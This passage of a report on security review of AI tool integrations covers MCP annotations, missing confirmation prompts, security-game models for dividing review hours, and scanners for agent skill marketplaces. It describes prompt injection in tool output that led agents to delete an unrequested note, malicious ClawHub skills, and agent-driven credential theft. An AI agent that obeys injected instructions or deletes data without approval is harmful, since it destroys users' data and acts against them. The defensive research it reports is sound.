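Developers choose whether to apply for Microsoft's certification, which is not a general condition of listing. Microsoft recommends it for apps with demanding governance needs and for apps that use Microsoft Graph, the interface to a customer's mail, files and other Microsoft 365 data. Developers with good security have the most reason to apply, because they expect to pass and the badge helps them sell. A missing badge could mean that the developer is careless, or just that it is small and didn't want months of paperwork. Microsoft reduces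 the burden by paying for the penetration test, within limits, if the developer doesn't already have one each year.

### Read-only and destructive labels

Platforms also ask developers to label individual tools. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), these labels are called *annotations* and include four yes-or-no hints about whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If a developer leaves out all four, an application should assume the riskier answer to each.

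Anthropic requires developers to mark each tool as read-only or destructive where the label applies. Claude can run read-only tools without asking each time, while destructive tools "always prompt", according to the checklist. However, a company's administrators can set write and delete tools to "Always allow", according to Anthropic's training material, and Anthropic also offers some users a mode that skips all approvals. The default on Anthropic's developer platform is more cautious, and an agent asks before it calls any tool from an MCP server.

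OpenAI requires developers to give an explicit yes or no for three of the hints, but not for the one about repeated calls. A tool that overwrites or cancels something counts as potentially destructive, even if a user could undo the action. ChatGPT uses the labels, the app's permissions, the context and the likely impact to determine whether to ask for confirmation, and it blocks some especially risky actions outright.

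In Claude, a deletion tool might run without a confirmation prompt if its developer has marked it as read-only. An automated scan is the only check Anthropic describes before listing a Community connector, and a scan of the tool's description may not show what the server does when someone calls the tool.

Even an honest label gives limited information. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools on servers in the official registry. They found that developers use the annotations widely, but that the annotations can't fully express what an agent needs to know to recover from a mistake, such as whether an action really happened or how to reverse it. For example, a flight-booking tool has the same label whether or not a particular ticket is refundable.

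### Popularity or access?

Reviewing the most popular tools covers the most users per hour of work, while reviewing the tools with the most access covers those that could do the most harm to each user. To compare these approaches, suppose a platform lists three tools that are equally likely to be compromised, and a full review of any of them takes 20 hours and is equally effective. All the figures are invented.

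| | Diagram tool | Mail assistant | Accounting connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500,000 | 20,000 | 300 |
| Loss per user after a compromise | $0.10 | $100 | $5,000 |
| Total loss | $50,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Users covered per hour of review | 25,000 | 1,000 | 15 |
| Loss covered per hour of review | $2,500 | $100,000 | $75,000 |

The platform should multiply each tool's users by the loss per user and review the tool with the largest total first, which here is the mail assistant. It would start with the diagram tool if it sorted by popularity, or the accounting connector if it sorted by access. Sorting by popularity is worse than sorting by access here, since the diagram tool would need 15 million users before its total loss matched the accounting connector's.

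Popularity is still a sensible guide for some reviews. If a tool crashes or returns wrong answers, the harm grows roughly with the number of people who use it. Anthropic's Verified review mainly tests whether tools work, so its trigger suits that purpose. The trigger is much less suitable for a security check, because a connector with broad access and few users might never reach the review. New connectors have the same problem, because their first users connect before anyone knows whether the connector will be useful.

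The platforms also have different information about the tools they list. Google controls access to Gmail, so it knows which scopes an app requests and can refuse them. It is harder for a directory of tool servers to check permissions, because a connector may get them from an unrelated accounting company. Anthropic and OpenAI can read the tool descriptions and annotations, but developers write those, and usage figures are easier to collect and harder to dispute.

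Anthropic and OpenAI take account of access when they ban money transfers or the collection of health information. These bans limit what can enter their directories, but they don't distinguish a connector that reads a public calendar from one that reads every contract a company has signed. A directory could review tools more closely if they can read a whole mailbox or file store, starting with the most popular.

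A tool's popularity matters much less to a deployer than to a platform, because a platform tries to reduce losses across all its customers and a deployer only has to consider its own. Each of the 300 companies using the hypothetical accounting connector could lose $5,000 through it, far more than through the diagram tool. These companies should review the connector first, even if the platform reasonably reviews the mail assistant first.

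### When each side expects the other to check

The official MCP registry leaves most checking to others. Model Context Protocol's moderation policy tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they deliberately keep servers with security vulnerabilities. When they remove a server, its description usually remains available through the registry's interface with the status "deleted", and other catalogues have to detect the change themselves.

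Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced its registry as a place where developers publish information about their own servers for other catalogues to select from. Model Context Protocol checks who owns a server's name but leaves security scanning to package stores, such as npm and PyPI, and to the catalogues that copy the registry's entries.

The package stores can't cover everything. The registry also lists remote servers, which run on the developer's own machines and may have no public package to scan. A store that checks for malicious code may also have no grounds to reject a tool description written to mislead a model.

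The moderation policy relies on catalogues such as GitHub's own MCP registry for closer moderation. At launch, GitHub described its registry as a curated list but also planned for servers in the official registry to "automatically appear" there. That has only partly happened. Wolfe-Jam, a developer who wanted several servers listed, counted about 97 on GitHub's list on 18 May 2026, when the official registry had thousands. A GitHub employee later replied that people still choose new servers by hand, but later versions of a listed server should arrive automatically from the official registry.

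The manual check may therefore cover only a tool's first version. The official registry relies on catalogues like GitHub's for close review, so a harmful update could pass through it. The update could then reach GitHub's list because someone there had approved an earlier version. The employee didn't say whether GitHub scans these updates, and a package store might catch the harmful code first. But neither registry's published rules guarantee that a person will review the update.

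A similar gap affects confirmation prompts. A tool server can ask the user before it deletes something, or the AI application can ask before it passes on the request. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read source code from both sides and estimated that 90% of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation step on the server. Of 25 popular open-source applications, 16 had no approval step by default. One server, for the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation because its author expects the application to ask.

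Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could act without anyone's approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowered the share to 47.5%. They classified those seven from their documentation, so the lower figure depends on the documentation being accurate.

They also tested whether the missing prompts matter. They asked agents to delete one note, and hid an instruction in a tool's output to delete a second note. One of the five inexpensive models they tried never deleted the second note. The other four deleted it in 479 of 960 runs.

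If applications asked for approval unless a tool's label called it read-only or non-destructive, the share of destructive tools that could run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Most of the benefit comes from treating unlabelled tools as dangerous. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools with labels that make them look safe, and this figure would be higher if the sample included destructive tools that the researchers' software had missed. Users would also be interrupted much more often. Among harmless tools that the software wrongly flagged as destructive, the share that triggers a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who see that many prompts may start approving them without reading them.

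### Do users read a badge as a promise of safety?

There is little direct evidence about how people understand badges on AI tools, but a small study of password managers suggests that people can assume a badge covers more than it does. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (2025), participants used a password manager with an icon on each feature that had been mathematically checked. Six of the ten correctly identified those features, but three thought the icon covered the whole product, and one of them explained that it had appeared in several places. Participants also said they would trust a verified password manager more. Ten people are too few to estimate how common the mistake is, and the researchers thought their own explanation might have led participants to confuse verification with security.

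Suppliers have a reason to let readers overestimate how closely their tools were reviewed. When Anthropic accepted Manifestly's checklist software into its directory in August 2026, Manifestly (2026) announced that Anthropic had "reviewed and accepted" its server, which now appeared as an "official connector". The announcement doesn't state which label the connector received. Under the rules for Community listings, a supplier could describe an automated scan in much the same words. Anthropic's label "Verified" can also mislead readers, who have to open a help page to learn that it doesn't refer to a security audit.

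AI agents may ignore badges. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether coding assistants check signs of trustworthiness before they install research software. When these signs were present, the assistants took any step to verify the software in only 8 of 1,344 trials, and seven of those eight involved the same project. They took no such step in any of the 384 trials without the signs. The study covered software packages rather than tool directories, but it gives a company little reason to expect that an agent choosing its own tools will prefer reviewed ones.

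## How should a fixed budget be divided when attackers choose the target?

Even after sorting its integrations into tiers, a company has to decide how to divide its limited review hours. The best choice depends on whether attacks arrive regardless of what the company reviews, as equipment failures do, or whether attackers look at the defences before choosing a target.

### Three tools and 20 hours

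A hypothetical company has 20 hours to review three tools. It believes the reachable loss is $100,000 for a payroll connector, $60,000 for a contract-search tool and $5,000 for a room-booking tool. An attack on an unreviewed tool succeeds with probability *p*. After *x*ᵢ hours of review on tool *i*, that probability falls to

*p* · exp(−*x*ᵢ/*k*)

The constant *k* is larger when review reduces risk more slowly. The company assumes that *p* is 0.2 and *k* is 10 hours, so about seven hours of review halve an attack's chance of success. The first hour on a tool removes the most risk because reviewers tend to find the obvious faults first. No amount of review removes all the risk. All the figures are invented.

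Suppose first that tool *i* receives *a*ᵢ attacks a year, whatever the company does. The expected yearly loss from that tool is *a*ᵢ*L*ᵢ*p* · exp(−*x*ᵢ/*k*), where *L*ᵢ is its reachable loss. Another hour of review removes roughly 1/*k* of this amount. The company should give each hour to the tool where it removes the most expected loss. When the budget runs out, the last hour spent on each reviewed tool will have removed the same amount. A tool gets no review if its first hour would remove less than that.

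Suppose the attacker sees how the company has divided its hours and picks the best target. If the attacker gains whatever the company loses, the expected gain from attacking tool *i* is *L*ᵢ*p* · exp(−*x*ᵢ/*k*), and only the largest gain matters. The company should therefore spend hours on the tool with the largest gain until that gain equals the next largest, then lower both together, and so on until the hours run out.

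Before any review, an attacker can expect to gain $20,000 from the payroll connector, $12,000 from the contract tool and $1,000 from the room-booking tool. The company spends the first 5.1 hours on the payroll connector, which lowers the attacker's expected gain there to $12,000. It splits the other 14.9 hours equally between the payroll connector and the contract tool, for totals of 12.55 and 7.45 hours. The attacker can then expect $5,700 from either one. The room-booking tool gets no hours, and would get none until the budget reached about 55 hours, because below that an attacker would still prefer the other two.

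### How different are the two rules?

Both rules give the same hours if attacks are equally frequent on all three tools, but they differ when the company has recorded more attacks on one tool than another. If the contract tool has had three attacks a year and the others one each, the fixed-rate rule gives the contract tool 12.94 hours and the payroll connector 7.06.

If the pattern continues, allocating hours by past attack rates is the right choice, with an expected loss of $20,700 a year compared with $23,800 under the levelled hours. But if all five attacks go to the best available target, the payroll connector, the expected loss is $9,900 per attack, or $49,400 a year. The levelled hours would limit this to $28,500. With these numbers, wrongly trusting past attack rates costs the company about $21,000 a year, compared with about $3,000 for wrongly assuming that attackers choose the best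 target.

Brown and Cox (2011) object to using fixed probabilities for terrorist attacks in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Attackers can research their options before choosing, so an estimate that treats an attack like a component failure is a poor guide to where the defender should hedge.

The contrast between the rules is sharper if review has no diminishing returns. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) assumes that each unit of defence removes the same amount of risk from a site. The best policy against chance events is then to concentrate defence on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against a strategic attacker is to spread it to reduce the damage at the worst site.

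Golany and colleagues also point out that neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion to risk. Proportional division happens to work well for the company's three tools. They get 12.1, 7.3 and 0.6 hours, and the attacker's best gain is about $5,950. But if the company had 100 tools like the room-booking tool instead of one, proportional division would give them 15 of the 20 hours, and the attacker could expect $14,800 from the payroll connector. The levelling rule would still limit the attacker's best gain to $5,700.

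### The cost of a wrong ranking

The levelling rule depends on knowing the losses. Suppose the room-booking tool's account can also open the folder where the company keeps its contracts, so its true reachable loss is $60,000. Nobody has reviewed the tool, and an attacker who discovers this access can expect to gain $12,000.

| How the company divides 20 hours | Payroll | Contracts | Room booking | Attacker's best gain if room booking is worth $5,000 | Attacker's best gain if it is worth $60,000 |
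|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on payroll | 20 | 0 | 0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Equally | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | $10,300 | $10,300 |
| Levelled for a $5,000 loss | 12.55 | 7.45 | 0 | $5,700 | $12,000 |
| Levelled for a $60,000 loss | 10.07 | 4.96 | 4.96 | $7,300 | $7,300 |

A correct ranking would have limited the attacker to $7,300. Splitting the hours equally ignores the losses, but it still does better than levelling based on a badly wrong estimate.

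A short check of what the room-booking tool can reach would be worthwhile. Suppose the check takes one hour, leaving the company 19 hours to divide, and always reveals the true loss but does nothing else. If the tool really is minor, losing that hour raises the attacker's best gain by about $300. If the tool is not minor, the check lowers that gain from $12,000 to about $7,550. The check is therefore worth making if there is more than about a 6% chance that the company has misjudged the tool this badly.

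Less effective reviews are also a reason to concentrate the hours on fewer tools. A *k* of 10 is optimistic. It means a 20-hour review prevents 86% of successful attacks, whereas the earlier example with 500 suppliers assumed only 30%. A *k* of about 56 would match that 30%. All 20 hours would then go to the payroll connector, because the attacker could still expect $14,000 from it after the review, more than from the unreviewed contract tool.

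### Pushing attackers elsewhere

Most of the theory behind the levelling rule comes from research on defending cities and buildings. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) works out how a defender should best divide resources in four settings. In the simplest, protecting one site doesn't protect the others. In the other three, the defender can also buy protection that covers every site, must also guard against natural threats, or doesn't know which targets the attacker prefers. A company with many integrations faces all three complications.

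The levelling rule still applies when the attacker's gains differ from the defender's losses. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) shows that a defender who moves first should still minimise the attacker's maximum gain in this case. The defender has a single best allocation in this game and doesn't need to randomise. A company would therefore level the attacker's gains, which it rarely knows as well as its own losses.

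Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, study a defender who is unsure of those gains. They find that the defender should sometimes leave a location undefended, and sometimes keep one more vulnerable even if making it safer would cost nothing. In a plain-language summary with the same title, Bier (2005) explains that an asset can be "too secure" because protecting it pushes the attacker towards something more valuable.

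In an invented example, a marketing tool holds a mailing list worth $60,000 to a thief, but losing it would cost the company only $10,000. A design tool holds product plans worth $50,000 to a thief and $100,000 to the company. If an attack on either tool succeeds 20% of the time, the thief expects to gain $12,000 from the list and $10,000 from the plans, so attacks the list. The company's expected loss is $2,000. A review that halves the chance of a successful attack on the list cuts the thief's expected gain from it to $6,000. The thief then attacks the plans instead, and the company's expected loss rises to $20,000.

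Hardly any company knows enough about attackers to leave a tool weak on purpose, so the example is more useful as a warning against reviewing tools because they are easy to review. Bier gives an example of this mistake in public spending. After 2001, Congress guaranteed every US state at least 0.75% of the money for state terrorism preparedness grants, however unlikely an attack there was. Giving every department in a company the same number of reviews would have a similar effect, although a small share for each could be a reasonable hedge if the rankings are unreliable.

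Bier and colleagues also find that one central defender does better than several separate ones. A team that protects only its own assets benefits when an attack moves to another team, so each team spends more than is worthwhile for the whole group. The same applies to companies. If one company refuses to connect a weak tool, an attacker may use the tool to enter another company. But if a reviewer persuades the supplier to fix the flaw, every customer benefits. Too little review may then get done, because each customer can wait for someone else to do it.

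Bier concludes that defending a very large number of similar targets individually is "a hopeless task", because any one of them is so unlikely to be attacked that protecting it isn't worth the cost. The defender has to concentrate on a few attractive targets or make attacks more costly in general.

The model assumes the attacker sees the defences. Bier concludes that a defender who has divided resources well should make its defences public, since attackers who know that the most valuable targets are protected may choose less valuable ones or give up. A defender who has protected the wrong things should prefer secrecy. A company can therefore announce that every tool with access to a full mailbox gets a close review, but it has less reason to publish the list of tools that nobody examined, because some of them are probably in the wrong tier.

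### Random patrols

The levelling rule assumes that every extra hour helps a little, but some defences work only when complete. Bier's example is the air marshal, an armed officer who travels on a passenger flight. One marshal can't be split among ten flights, so it helps to keep secret which flight has one.

Suppose a complete review of one of the company's tools would stop every attack on it, half a review would stop none, and the company can afford only one complete review. If it always reviews the payroll connector, the attacker targets the contract tool and expects to gain $12,000. If it instead chooses at random, reviewing the payroll connector with probability 62.5% and the contract tool with probability 37.5%, the attacker expects to gain $7,500 from targeting either. This works only if the attacker can't find out which tool the company picked, which a public "Verified" badge would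 reveal.

Researchers call these problems *security games*. In the usual version, a *Stackelberg game*, the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker responds. *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024) explains that planners assume the worst case, an intruder who knows the whole patrol plan, and that randomising the schedule keeps it effective even then. The intruder may know how often guards visit each building but not where they will be on a given night.

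Several US agencies have used such schedules. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a system called ARMOR began planning patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007, and the police used it for the next ten years. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes a scheduler that the Federal Air Marshal Service adopted in 2009 and another that plans Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

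Researchers can't easily tell how many attacks these systems prevented, because attacks on airports are rare and they can't run controlled experiments with real terrorists. Ten years of use mainly shows that the police found ARMOR practical. *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports that a later project, TRUSTS, made a large field evaluation possible. TRUSTS plans fare inspections on public transport, where offences are common enough to count. The paper also reports that defenders did better when their models allowed for adversaries who make mistakes. A deployer of AI tools has the same difficulty measuring prevention, because it may go years without a breach however it divides its review hours.

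### When do spot checks deter?

A patrol is meant to be in the right place when an attack comes. Random spot checks can also stop an attack from being attempted, if the attacker has something to lose. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if nobody catches a malicious tool and loses *C* if somebody does. Reviewers check a share *q* of tools, and a check finds the problem with probability *d*. They catch the attacker with probability *qd*, so the attacker's expected gain is

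(1 − *qd*)*G* − *qdC*

This is zero or less when

*q* ≥ *G* / (*d*(*G* + *C*))

If the attacker's gain *G* is $10,000, the loss if caught *C* is $40,000 and the probability that a check detects the attack *d* is 0.8, a check rate of 25% is enough to deter the attack. Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone (2024) derive the same threshold in *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* for the case where inspectors always detect cheating. In their main application, parking at Stanford University, the gain is the permit price a driver avoids paying and the loss is a fine.

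Now suppose the attacker uses a free throwaway account and loses only $500 worth of effort when a reviewer catches the submission. The formula gives a required check rate of 119%, so even checking every tool would not deter the attacker. One submission in five would still get through, so the attacker would need five attempts on average, losing $2,000 on the four failures and gaining $10,000 from the success. At this detection rate, checks can deter the attacker only if getting caught costs at least $2,500.

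A platform can raise that cost by requiring a deposit, or a period of good behaviour before a tool can request broad permissions. OpenAI's identity and domain checks probably help too, though an attacker can buy a new domain cheaply. Better detection also reduces how often tools need to be checked.

The formula suits a dishonest developer with a valuable reputation, or a genuine supplier tempted to save money on security, for whom *G* is the saving and *C* is the lost contract. It fits an intruder inside a genuine supplier badly. If a customer had caught the people who stole Drift's tokens and cancelled its contract, Salesloft would have borne most of the cost. The thieves would have lost their access, but not their own reputation or money. Spot checks could still have given Salesloft a reason to protect the tokens better.

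Spreading checks thinly can fail to deter anyone, because deterrence has a threshold. Suppose a platform has four groups of 100 tools, must check 25% of a group to deter attackers there, and can make 60 checks. If it checks 15% of every group, it catches some bad tools but deters nobody. If it checks 25 tools in each of two groups, it deters attackers in both and has ten checks left over. Jalota and colleagues prove that the best plan provides full deterrence in some places, none in others, and partial deterrence in at most one.

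However, the model assumes that people can't move, so each decides only whether to cheat at their own location. If attackers can submit the same malicious tool under another category, they will choose one that the platform doesn't check. The result therefore applies better to suppliers that are fixed in one category, such as payroll companies, than to anonymous developers.

Jalota and colleagues also show that finding the exact best plan can be computationally intractable. But a simple rule that starts with the places offering the most benefit per inspector always does at least as well, if given one extra inspector, as the best plan with the original number. A company debating the finer details of its ranking formula may therefore do better to spend the money on another reviewer.

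Random checks can also reveal tools in the wrong tier, even when they deter nobody. In the earlier example, 15 of a firm's 480 low-tier suppliers had much broader access than the firm believed. A random sample of 30 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Finding one would be a sign that there are more.

### What workplace inspections show

Workplace safety provides good evidence on targeting. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. Each year from 1999 to 2014, an OSHA programme listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and about 7,000 with the next highest. When a local office couldn't inspect everything on its list, OSHA's software picked workplaces at random.

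Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery as an experiment. Using the lists for 2001 to 2010, they compared 6,977 cases in which the software selected a workplace with 9,164 in which it did not. They found that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. They valued the benefit at about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times OSHA's cost.

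They then estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented with different targets. Inspecting the workplaces with the most past injuries would have prevented 1.9 times as many as OSHA's programme did. Using machine learning to choose the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and using it to choose those where an inspection would help most, 2.2 times as many. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) points out that the rule based on past injuries, which uses a four-year average instead of one year's rate, achieves most of the gain and is much easier to explain.

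The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that injuries fell by 4%, or 0.8 per inspection over four years, in the main analysis the researchers had specified in advance. That result was just short of statistical significance. The larger published figure probably reflects, in part, an adjustment for workplaces that lost the lottery but got an inspection later.

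OSHA also picked at random only from workplaces that already had high injury rates. The comparison is therefore evidence that better targeting beats random selection within a roughly chosen high-injury group, not among all workplaces.

Targeting by past injuries works because accidents don't react to inspections. A faulty machine doesn't move to another factory when an inspector arrives. Employers could have reacted, but Johnson and colleagues found no sign that they did. Workplaces just above the cutoff for a list were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Among workplaces that OSHA didn't inspect, injuries were about the same on both sides of the cutoff. Employers also didn't seem to report fewer injuries to stay off the lists.

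If a company reviews every tool with access to more than 1,000 customer records, an attacker would probably use that cutoff to avoid review, for example by building a tool that requests 999. Past attacks are also a poor guide to future ones after a company changes its defences, because attackers who came through one tool can try another.

The lack of reaction from employers is only weak evidence that spot checks don't deter. OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year. People can't respond to a risk they don't know about, so a platform that wants to deter careless suppliers should publish its check rate, but not the names of the tools it will check next.

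For accidental harm from integrations, a company can reasonably follow Johnson and colleagues' recommendation to use past records to predict where reviewers will prevent the most harm, and send them there. Conversable Economist suggests keeping some randomness even in workplace inspections. The case for randomness is stronger with integrations, because attackers can work out which tools a purely predictable plan will leave unreviewed.

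### Attackers who can try every supplier

The model so far assumes that an attacker can pick one target with no effort. But finding a way into a piece of software used to take skilled work, which protected obscure tools. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that an attacker has to analyse the software, write an attack and test it, and that this takes about the same effort whether the software has a hundred users or a million. Attackers therefore concentrated on widely used systems.

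*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025) argued that language models could change this. The models of the time seemed unable to break into the most secure systems, but they could already find and exploit simple flaws in software with few users. AI agents have improved a great deal since. Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's data through ordinary business software. According to Google's threat intelligence team, a criminal group also used a system of several agents to collect thousands of third-party credentials (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, expects criminals to prefer attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

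If AI simply doubles the chance that an attack on any tool succeeds, the best division of review hours stays the same, because every tool's risk doubles. The attacker's best gain rises from $5,700 to $11,400, and the company would need about 14 more hours to bring it back down.

Lower attack costs matter more for the low tier. An attack on the room-booking tool has an expected gain of $1,000, so it isn't worthwhile if it costs the attacker $3,000. If it costs $100, it is worthwhile, and so are attacks on every similar tool. If the company had 480 such tools and an attacker tried them all, the expected loss would be $480,000, compared with $11,400 from the payroll connector and the contract tool after review. The $480,000 figure is too high if several tools lead to the same data, since a thief gains little by copying the same customer list twice.

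Even so, the 20 hours should go where they went before. With equal attack rates, an hour on the payroll connector or the contract tool still removes more risk than an hour on any one of the 480. Halving the risk of all 480 would take about 3,300 hours and prevent $240,000 of loss, or about $72 for each hour of review, which may not cover the reviewer's pay. Bier's conclusion about large numbers of targets therefore still holds, but for a different reason. She reasoned that an attacker was unlikely to choose any given small target, which doesn't apply to an attacker who tries them all.

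A wrong ranking is also more dangerous when attackers can search easily, because the company can no longer count on them to make the same mistakes about which tools matter. If attackers examine only well-known products, the room-booking tool's hidden access to the contracts may go unnoticed for years. But an agent that tests every supplier will probably find it, perhaps before the company does.

Defenders can use AI too. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) lists tasks that language models make easier, including reading unfamiliar code, writing small tests and examining many targets at once, and these help reviewers as much as attackers. In the model, if AI makes each hour of review twice as effective, the attacker's best gain falls from $5,700 to $2,100. If AI also doubles the attacker's chance of success, the gain is $4,200, still lower than before. But the paper distinguishes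 between finding a flaw and getting a fix accepted. A company that finds a flaw in a supplier's product usually has to wait for the supplier to fix it, while an attacker can use it immediately.

The model works least well when many tools lead to the same system. Suppose ten tools can reach one customer database, each gives an attacker an independent 20% chance of getting in, and the attacker tries them all. The chance that at least one works is 89%. A review that made one tool completely safe would lower that only to 87%. The company would do better to protect the database itself, which corresponds to the defences in Powell's framework that cover every site at once.

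## How much of the lowest tier can automated screening cover?

Software can scan every integration in the lowest tier, including the thousands that nobody has time to read. How much this helps depends on what the scanner can access and how many harmless tools it flags, because a person usually has to check each flag. Most published tests use skills, which suit scanners because their files are available to read.

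### What each kind of scan can see

The oldest method compares a tool's files with known malware. The scanner computes each file's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, and looks it up in a database. Google's scanning service VirusTotal also runs files through about 70 antivirus engines (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026). This works well on known malware, but a harmful instruction in ordinary English isn't malware in that sense. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), VirusTotal flagged none of 19 skills that contained *prompt injection*, text written to make a model act against its user's wishes.

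*Pattern-based scanning* searches code and text for suspicious features, such as a command that deletes files or a password left in the source. It is fast and can identify the exact line, but it can't determine the line's purpose. For example, a backup tool may read files and send them elsewhere for legitimate reasons. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, ran public rules for YARA, a general pattern-matching program, on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The harmless skills set off more alerts on average (106) than the malicious ones (60).

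A language model can read a tool's code and instructions together and compare them with the tool's stated purpose. For example, it can flag a weather skill that opens a password file, which a forecast doesn't need. But it can also misjudge unfamiliar code, and the text it reads may include instructions meant to mislead it.

A scanner can also run the tool in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. Truong-Le and colleagues had an AI agent try out each skill for up to five minutes. The agent skipped dangerous actions but recorded that the skill had called for them. A harmful skill can still run without incident during a test, because some behaviour appears only under other conditions.

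Running the skills made the largest difference in this test. A language model that only read the skills caught 54 of the 80 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. When it also had the record of each run, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. Adding pattern matches raised the number caught to 68, still with five false alarms. Pattern matches without the run records made the model flag too few skills, and it caught only 28 of the malicious ones.

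### ClawHub before and after scanning

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on its user's computer, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. The agent can run commands and change files, so a malicious skill can reach almost everything on the machine unless the user has isolated it (VirusTotal, 2026).

ClawHub at first put few limits on who could publish. In early 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then listed and found 341 malicious ones, according to Koi's *ClawHavoc*. Most posed as useful tools, such as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers, and included instructions to first install another program, which was malware. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

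The attackers were less inventive than those totals suggest. Of the first 341 malicious skills, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign and used nearly identical tactics. A scanner that recognises one of them should recognise most of the others, so automated screening was a sensible response.

In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. If VirusTotal has no existing analysis of a package, a language model analyzes the whole package and describes its behavior. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a "benign" verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw cautioned that the scan would miss some malicious instructions. It had also begun letting signed-in users report suspicious skills, according to The Hacker News.

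Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Three delivered malware. The fourth posed as a financial adviser and steered users towards products that paid its author a commission, and the fifth drew agents into a cryptocurrency scheme that enriched its operator. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

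Five misses are few for a marketplace of that size, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so we can't calculate a miss rate. Two of the five skills closely followed a campaign that Koi had already described in February. The commission scheme would be harder for any scanner to judge, because honest comparison services also earn commissions.

In June, ClawHub announced it was adding SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that combines pattern checks with a language model. According to OpenClaw, a review step called ClawScan weighs the scanners' results alongside a skill's origin and moderation history, then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

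Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the scanners' results for 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but 82% of those were flagged by only one. ClawScan judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14, probably because VirusTotal checks bundled files for malware while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. No scanner had flagged 50 of the 206, and for those ClawScan relied on other evidence, such as where the skill came from. A language model produced the ClawScan verdicts, so these figures measure how far automated systems agree, not which one is right.

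ClawScan also judged 38% of the skills suspicious. One was a controller for Roku television devices by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It was genuine, but it could take commands through channels that its description didn't properly disclose. Users probably pay less attention to a warning that appears on more than a third of a marketplace's skills.

### Why most flags are wrong

Malicious tools are rare, so even an accurate scanner mostly flags harmless ones. In a hypothetical catalogue of 20,000 tools, suppose 100 are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 90 malicious tools and 398 harmless ones.

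The scanner catches 90 malicious tools and misses 10. It also flags 398 of the 19,900 harmless tools, so only about 18% of its 488 flags are correct. If a person spends 20 minutes on each flag, checking them all takes about 163 hours.

The share of flags that are right is the scanner's *precision*, and the share of malicious tools it catches is its *recall*. If *m* is the share of tools that are malicious, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of harmless tools that the scanner flags, then

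precision = *mr* / (*mr* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

In the catalogue, *m* is 0.5%. If researchers tested the same scanner on a collection in which half the tools were malicious, its precision would be 98%. High precision in a published test is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a marketplace would get.

The scanner is well worth using even with a precision of 18%. Fully reviewing all 20,000 tools at 20 hours each would take 400,000 hours. Unflagged tools are also safer to accept, since about one in 1,950 of them is malicious, compared with one in 200 of all the tools.

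The people who check the flags make mistakes too. If they get used to false alarms and wrongly dismiss a tenth of the flagged malicious tools, nine more get through, almost as many as the scanner missed.

### How accurate are real scanners?

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test collection of 9,740 skills, 7,505 of them malicious, from 13 public sources. They trained simple classifiers that learn which words are common in malicious skills, and compared the best one with three existing scanners on skills from sources the classifier had not seen.

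The table gives results from this study and two others. The last column applies each scanner's measured rates to the invented catalogue of 20,000 tools, assuming each flag takes 20 minutes.

| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious / harmless skills | Malicious caught | Harmless flagged | Hours to check flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
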